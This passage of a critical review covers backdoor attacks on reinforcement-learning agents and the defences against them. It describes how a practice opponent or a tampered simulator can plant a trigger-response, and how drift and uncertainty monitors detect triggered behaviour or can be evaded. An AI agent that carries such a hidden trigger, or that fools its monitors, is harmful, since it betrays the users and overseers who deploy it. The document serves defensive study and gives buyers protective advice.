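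The protection also takes a lot of computation. Each replacement action in the races takes about 2,000 simulated steps, so 25 replacements take 50,000 steps, as many as the state-action pairs on which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned agents for PolicyCleanse. In the radio network, where planning is simpler, a replacement took about 26 milliseconds, fast enough for a control loop that allows between 10 milliseconds and a second. Even for the less responsive agents, the defence there restored data rates to above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the normal agent's 12.1.

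### Watching for drift

A monitor does not need to know the trigger if the agent's own behaviour gives the backdoor away. *BehaviorGuard* compares the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions with their usual values:

drift at step t = ½ · Σ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)², over actions k

Here pₜ,ₖ is the probability of action k at step t, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean games. Suppose an action has a mean probability of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A probability of 0.25 then adds 0.5 to the drift score, while a probability of 0.40 adds 8.

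For two-player games, the detector combines the average drift, the share of steps with rare drift values, and a measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift changes. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, it caught 88% to 92% of attacks in three BACKDOORL games. Without the measure of abrupt change, it caught 45% to 52%. One likely reason is that backdoored Atari agents had unusually scattered drift scores, while backdoored sumo wrestlers had unusually uniform ones, which a detector that checks only for large deviations is poorly suited to catch.

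If the drift stays high for five steps, BehaviorGuard begins to intervene. At each step it has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with a reference action taken from clean games. The paper compared this with two methods that identify the trigger and then retrain the agent. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, find the trigger with techniques for explaining a policy's decisions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, reconstruct it by solving an optimisation problem. These are the winning rates against the trigger:

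| Defence | Run to Goal (ants) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIRD | 42.4% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| SHINE | 45.2% | 47.2% | 35.8% |
| BehaviorGuard | 49.7% | 47.8% | 36.6% |

SHINE and BehaviorGuard clearly beat plain retraining in all three games, while BIRD's 1.5-point lead over retraining in Sumo was too small to count as a difference. BehaviorGuard restored the agents to about their normal level, but in two of the games it led SHINE by less than a point, which is too little to be meaningful over 1,000 rounds. The paper's results do not support its claim that SHINE "struggles" with the triggers in these games.

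Researchers disagree about how well SHINE works in general. *BehaviorGuard* also found it strong on Atari, where it restored the scores of backdoored agents in Pong and Breakout to normal or better. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce SHINE on the same two games, using its official code and exchanging emails with its first author, but could not reach the published performance. The two groups used different methods to plant their Atari backdoors, which may explain part of the disagreement. Neither result shows how well SHINE would work against BACKDOORL if other researchers ran it.

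BehaviorGuard's user needs recordings of games known to be free of the trigger, because the method takes its usual values, thresholds and reference actions from clean games. New opponents or an updated agent may require fresh recordings. The researchers did not test BehaviorGuard against attackers who deliberately keep the drift low, and they leave this for future work.

It is also unclear how the method applies to these games. The drift score needs a list of possible actions with a probability for each, but a humanoid chooses continuous values for 17 joints. The paper describes the BACKDOORL games as continuous-action tasks, yet leaves extending the method to continuous actions for future work. It does not explain how the probabilities were calculated.

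BehaviorGuard picks its reference actions by time step, without matching them to the agent's current posture. A movement that suits an upright humanoid at step 40 could easily topple one that is already leaning. It is surprising that replacing actions this way restored normal winning rates, and the result needs independent confirmation.

### Watching for unfamiliar behaviour

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) measure how unfamiliar the agent's behaviour is. They record 20,000 games in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The model learns to predict a game's final reward from the agent's observations and actions, but the detector uses only the uncertainty and does not need the agent's parameters.

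The uncertainty is low near familiar behaviour and rises with distance from it. In a simplified model with a single reference point and no noise, it is

1 − exp(−d² / w²)

where d is the distance from the reference point and w sets how quickly familiarity fades. At half of w the uncertainty is 0.22, and at twice w it is 0.98. The real model uses many reference points and compares summaries of the game so far, which a recurrent network produces.

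Those summaries are designed for complete games, but a monitor has to work while a game is still in progress. Guo and Huang therefore attach the endings of recorded games to the current one, calculate the uncertainty of the current step with each ending, and average the middle half of the results.

A theorem supporting the method states that steps after a trigger have higher expected uncertainty than normal ones. The proof assumes that the network places triggered steps farther from the reference points than it places normal steps. It therefore assumes most of what a user would want to know, so evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

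The experiments used the first four steps after a trigger, when there is still time to intervene. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Game | PolicyCleanse | SHINE | PolicyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
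| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.896 |
| Sumo | 0.708 | 0.816 | 0.881 |

PolicyGuard did best in the three humanoid games, and SHINE was slightly ahead in the ant game. The comparison puts PolicyCleanse at a disadvantage because it was designed to classify whole agents rather than single steps. SHINE also had an advantage because it could use the complete game before producing a result. In another setting, Guo and Huang found that search-based detectors did no better than chance.

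These scores would still mean many false alarms in use. Against a different backdoor in two Atari games, PolicyGuard caught 75% to 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a normal game of 60 steps would set off about six alarms. PolicyGuard also doesn't respond to alarms itself, so the user has to add a response, such as switching to a safe default action.

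Guo and Huang, unlike *BehaviorGuard*, tested an attacker who knows about the detector and chooses losing actions that the detector would classify as familiar. In the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass, the agent did not learn the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%. At higher rates it did, but it won far fewer ordinary games and its uncertainty rose well above normal. This is good evidence that the strategy works poorly, though an attacker could adapt in other ways.

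## How a tampered agent could reach a user

The attacks and defences so far all start with a user who already has a tampered agent. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent comes from a malicious developer, and that the user either hired the developer or downloaded the finished policy. The user can check the agent's program but not its parameters, and the agent does harm only if it later meets an opponent who knows the trigger.

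### How realistic the 2021 threat model is

People share trained policies online. For *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, Kathikar, Nair and colleagues collected about 110,000 models from Hugging Face, the most popular site for publishing trained models. Of these, 11,009 were in the reinforcement-learning category, which they describe as mostly video-game agents. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) still assume that a user outsources training or downloads a policy, and add that the user may fine-tune it before use.

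Inspecting the program is often harder than the threat model implies. Kathikar and colleagues found that only 19% of the reinforcement-learning models they collected came with a link to a code repository. BACKDOORL's scripted teacher would be easy to spot in the training code, but most users would never see that code.

The need for an opponent who knows the trigger limits the attack more. A developer with a single client may know where the agent will play, but someone who posts a policy publicly may never learn who uses it. They would have to find a copy in use and get into a game with it.

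Liu and colleagues object that an attacker with full control of training would not need a backdoor. That is true of an intruder in the user's own training system, but a malicious developer controls the agent only until delivery and can use a backdoor to keep some influence afterwards. The objection is stronger when applied to the attack's reach, because BACKDOORL can't affect a user who trains agents in-house.

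### A training partner that loses on purpose

SCAB (supply-chain backdoor), which Liu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, can affect such a user. The user trains the agent privately but downloads another agent for it to practise against. The attacker supplies only this training partner, which sees what an ordinary player would see and makes only legal moves. It plants the backdoor as follows:

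1. The partner normally plays to win. At each step there is a small chance that it starts the trigger, which in the main experiments is four steps of doing nothing.
2. A separate network watches how the game changes and infers the learning agent's next moves. It was over 99.5% accurate in all the games tested.
3. If those moves match the response that the attacker wants, the partner starts losing on purpose. Otherwise it goes back to playing to win.
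4. Once the agent has gained a set amount of reward, the partner plays to win again.

The agent learns that a certain response to the trigger earns reward, although nobody has changed its rewards directly. For this to work, the partner needs its own policy for losing quickly. In Pong, the partner avoids the ball, and in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist.

The table gives results for agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, when the chance of starting a trigger was 3%. The last two columns give the agent's average score when its opponent performs triggers for 10% or 30% of the game.

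| Game and network | Trigger success | Score, no trigger | Score, 10% | Score, 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

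According to the abstract, SCAB succeeds more than 90% of the time and cuts returns by 80% "with only 3% data corruption". These are the best results, and the 80% drop requires an opponent that stands idle for 30% of the game, which a spectator could easily notice. When the opponent is idle for 10% of the game, returns drop by 12% to 50%.

The share of training that is manipulated is also higher than 3%. In the published algorithm, 3% is the chance, at each step of ordinary play, that the partner starts a trigger. The partner would therefore play normally for about 33 steps, then spend four on the trigger. The trigger alone would take up about a tenth of its steps, and the partner also spends steps losing on purpose.

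SCAB includes a control that was missing from the 2021 experiments. In Pong, Liu and colleagues played an untampered agent against the trigger, and its score rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.4, as the share of the game filled by triggers rose to 30%. The opponent's standing idle therefore did not hurt a normal agent. In Surround, a backdoored agent produced the four-step response only 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent, so the response was fairly specific to the trigger.

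The attack is less stealthy than the paper suggests. The tampered convolutional Pong agent scored 15.3 without the trigger, compared with 18.9 for an untampered agent. In Simple Push, whose continuous actions make it more like BACKDOORL's robot games, the trigger worked 78.0% of the time, but without it the agent scored −42.7, compared with −24.4 for an untampered one. A user who could compare the agent with an untampered one would probably notice either gap.

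Liu and colleagues also report no noticeable differences in training statistics. But their table of these statistics uses a 1% trigger chance, while the main results use 3%, and even at 1% the average Surround game grew from 1,241 to 1,837 steps. A user without a clean run to compare might still miss the increase.

The SCAB researchers rebuilt BACKDOORL, the older attack, for Boxing to compare the two, and put the backdoor in 3% of the recorded games. The rebuilt attack's trigger worked 93.6% of the time, against 91.3% for SCAB. But the rebuilt agent only had to learn to stand idle for four steps after the trigger, whereas the original agent learned to throw the whole game. The comparison shows that SCAB can plant a short response about as reliably as cloning can. No one has yet tested whether a training partner could teach an agent to keep losing long after the trigger.

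Fine-tuning against normal players did little to remove the backdoor. After 128,000 further steps, trigger success in Surround fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and nearly all of that drop came in the first 102,400 steps. When triggers filled 30% of the game, fine-tuning raised the agent's score from 0.7 to 3.1, still far below the 9.4 it scored without triggers.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SCAB's partner has to keep track of its reward and switch between behaviours, which takes program logic beyond a plain neural network. The user in the 2021 threat model can recognise this kind of structure. Users may check a practice opponent less carefully than the agent they plan to deploy, but anyone who did check could find the extra logic. BACKDOORL avoids this weakness by cloning its script into one network. Cloning might also hide SCAB's logic, but Liu and colleagues leave concealing it to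 future work.

### A tampered simulator

The user may also introduce the backdoor by training an agent in a tampered simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious developer who releases a simulator for others to train in. Many robotics simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own code calculates the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change the rewards.

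Their attack, Daze, penalizes disobedience in another way. The simulator occasionally adds a trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores that action and shows the same state again without the trigger, so obeying does the agent no harm. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions are bad in almost any task, so the agent learns to obey.

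With triggers in 1% of steps, Daze produced the chosen action 92.4% to 98.5% of the time in three simulated robot tasks. Without the trigger, the agents performed about as well as untampered ones. Rathbun and colleagues also prove that any agent optimal in the tampered simulator always takes the chosen action when the trigger appears and is optimal at the real task.

The proof requires that triggered states never occur in ordinary play. This was easy to arrange in the three simulated tasks, because the trigger was an extra number attached to the agent's observation. An opponent's legal moves can occur in any game, so the proof doesn't directly apply to a trigger like BACKDOORL's. An attacker whose simulator also controlled the opponent could still try the same method, but nobody has tested this.

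A tampered simulator also undermines several defences. If a user's only simulator comes from the attacker, the user can't reliably search for triggers in it and has no clean games for training a monitor.

### Tests on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues transferred agents trained with Daze to two kinds of physical robot. When the trigger was present, a wheeled robot accelerated into another at an intersection, and a robot carrying a ball turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. The reported success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% for these tasks come from the simulated training phase, although the paper's results table lists them under "Real World Environments". The physical evidence consists of demonstrations and speed recordings from two runs.

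*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* tests a backdoor on a physical robot, a small wheeled one that navigates by camera and laser range-finder. The attacker tampers with 5% of the robot's training steps, and the trigger is a printed patch on the floor. When the robot saw the patch, it carried out the attacker's chosen movement in 83.5% of trials if trained with PPO and 76.3% if trained with another algorithm. Without the patch, the backdoored PPO robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, close to the clean robot's 91.1%.

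Neither experiment used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger, so BACKDOORL still has no physical test. In the floor-patch experiment, success fell to 43.4% when the researchers trained the robot on a single fixed patch instead of a varied family of patches. An opponent's movement would also look different from every distance and angle, so a physical version of BACKDOORL would probably need varied examples of its trigger during training.

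### Evidence from real supply chains

Liu and colleagues argue that these routes matter in practice. They write that users have downloaded over 2.6 billion pre-trained models from Hugging Face, often for reinforcement learning in areas such as self-driving cars and trading. They give no source for the number, but it is plausible as a count of downloads, because *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the site's download history, counted 2.2 billion between June 2020 and August 2025.

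These totals cover every kind of model, so we can infer little from them about game-playing or robot policies. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), about 1,500 language models alone accounted for over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the top 200 of its more than two million models receive 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of its models have fewer than 200 downloads each. An attacker who only uploads a backdoored policy should therefore expect few users.

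Liu and colleagues also cite the study by Kathikar and colleagues for the claim that more than 40% of externally sourced models contain exploitable vulnerabilities. The study team's own presentation does not include this figure. It reports a scan of 29,168 code repositories, most of them copies of others. The scan found 5.9 million flaws, about 83% of them low in severity. Only 9% of the models linked to a repository. According to Indiana University, where the team works, the scanners applied fixed rules to source code, so they could not have found a behaviour hidden in a network's parameters.

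There is good evidence of malicious models, but of a different kind. According to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face's AI Platform* (2024), a researcher at the security firm JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. Lemos, in the security news site Dark Reading, describes two more that Hugging Face's automatic checks missed. Both exploited Pickle, a file format that can run code on the user's computer when the file is opened.

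A scanner can look for hostile code in a model file, and a safer format can keep it out. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, found growing use of SafeTensors, a format designed as a more secure replacement for Pickle. Neither measure protects against BACKDOORL, because its network runs no hostile code and its parameters are just as harmful in the safer format.

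Neither these sources nor Liu and colleagues report a backdoored reinforcement-learning policy in real use. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since an agent with a good backdoor plays normally until someone triggers it, and even then it may seem only to have played badly. For now, the reasons for concern are experiments and attackers' known interest in model-sharing sites.

### The claims about cars and trading

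Wang and colleagues introduce BACKDOORL by saying that safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars and automated trading already use competitive reinforcement learning. For cars, they cite a 2016 paper on a training method and a 2017 paper presenting a driving simulator. For trading, they cite a 2006 study of a currency-trading system and a 2017 news report that JPMorgan had developed a robot to execute trades.

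The JPMorgan report comes closest to showing real use, but a bank that develops its own robot does not fit a threat model in which the user outsources training or downloads a policy. The other three works are research, and a simulator or a training method is poor evidence that anyone has deployed such agents.

Liu and colleagues cite the same four works to support their claim that people download models for these purposes. All four date from 2017 or earlier, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes Hugging Face as the main site for sharing models only since 2019. The four works therefore can't show that carmakers or traders get policies there.

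The danger is easier to imagine for cars than for trading. A driver can perform a trigger in front of a particular car, as *Stop-and-Go* showed with a simulated insurance attack. In a large market, many other traders affect the prices an agent sees, so the agent might have trouble recognising an attacker's sequence of orders. Both attacks are possible, but there is no evidence that the necessary supply chain exists.

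### What a buyer can do

A buyer can start by recording who trained the policy, with what code, in which simulator and against which partners. Jones and colleagues recommend that model-sharing sites track the lineage of models, which would make this easier. The buyer should also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Even a trusted developer's model may be tampered with later. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a flaw in a Hugging Face conversion service that could have let attackers replace other users' models. A fingerprint would reveal a later swap, but not a backdoor that was there from the start.

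Buyers who train or fine-tune an agent should control what it trains against. They can use copies of the agent as opponents, so they don't need an outside one. If they use an outside opponent, its program should not contain reward counters or switches between policies. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators whose code the buyer can inspect, though they warn that inspection can miss things.

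Before deployment, the buyer should test the agent against opponents that pause, sidestep and move oddly, and compare it with an agent trained independently. The search methods can extend these tests to behaviour the testers did not think to try, preferably in a simulator that did not come from the seller. They work best on backdoors like BACKDOORL's, which make the agent fail outright. SCAB's four idle steps may harm the agent's performance only slightly each time, so a search based on falls or unusually low rewards could miss them. Liu and colleagues did not test such a search against their attack.
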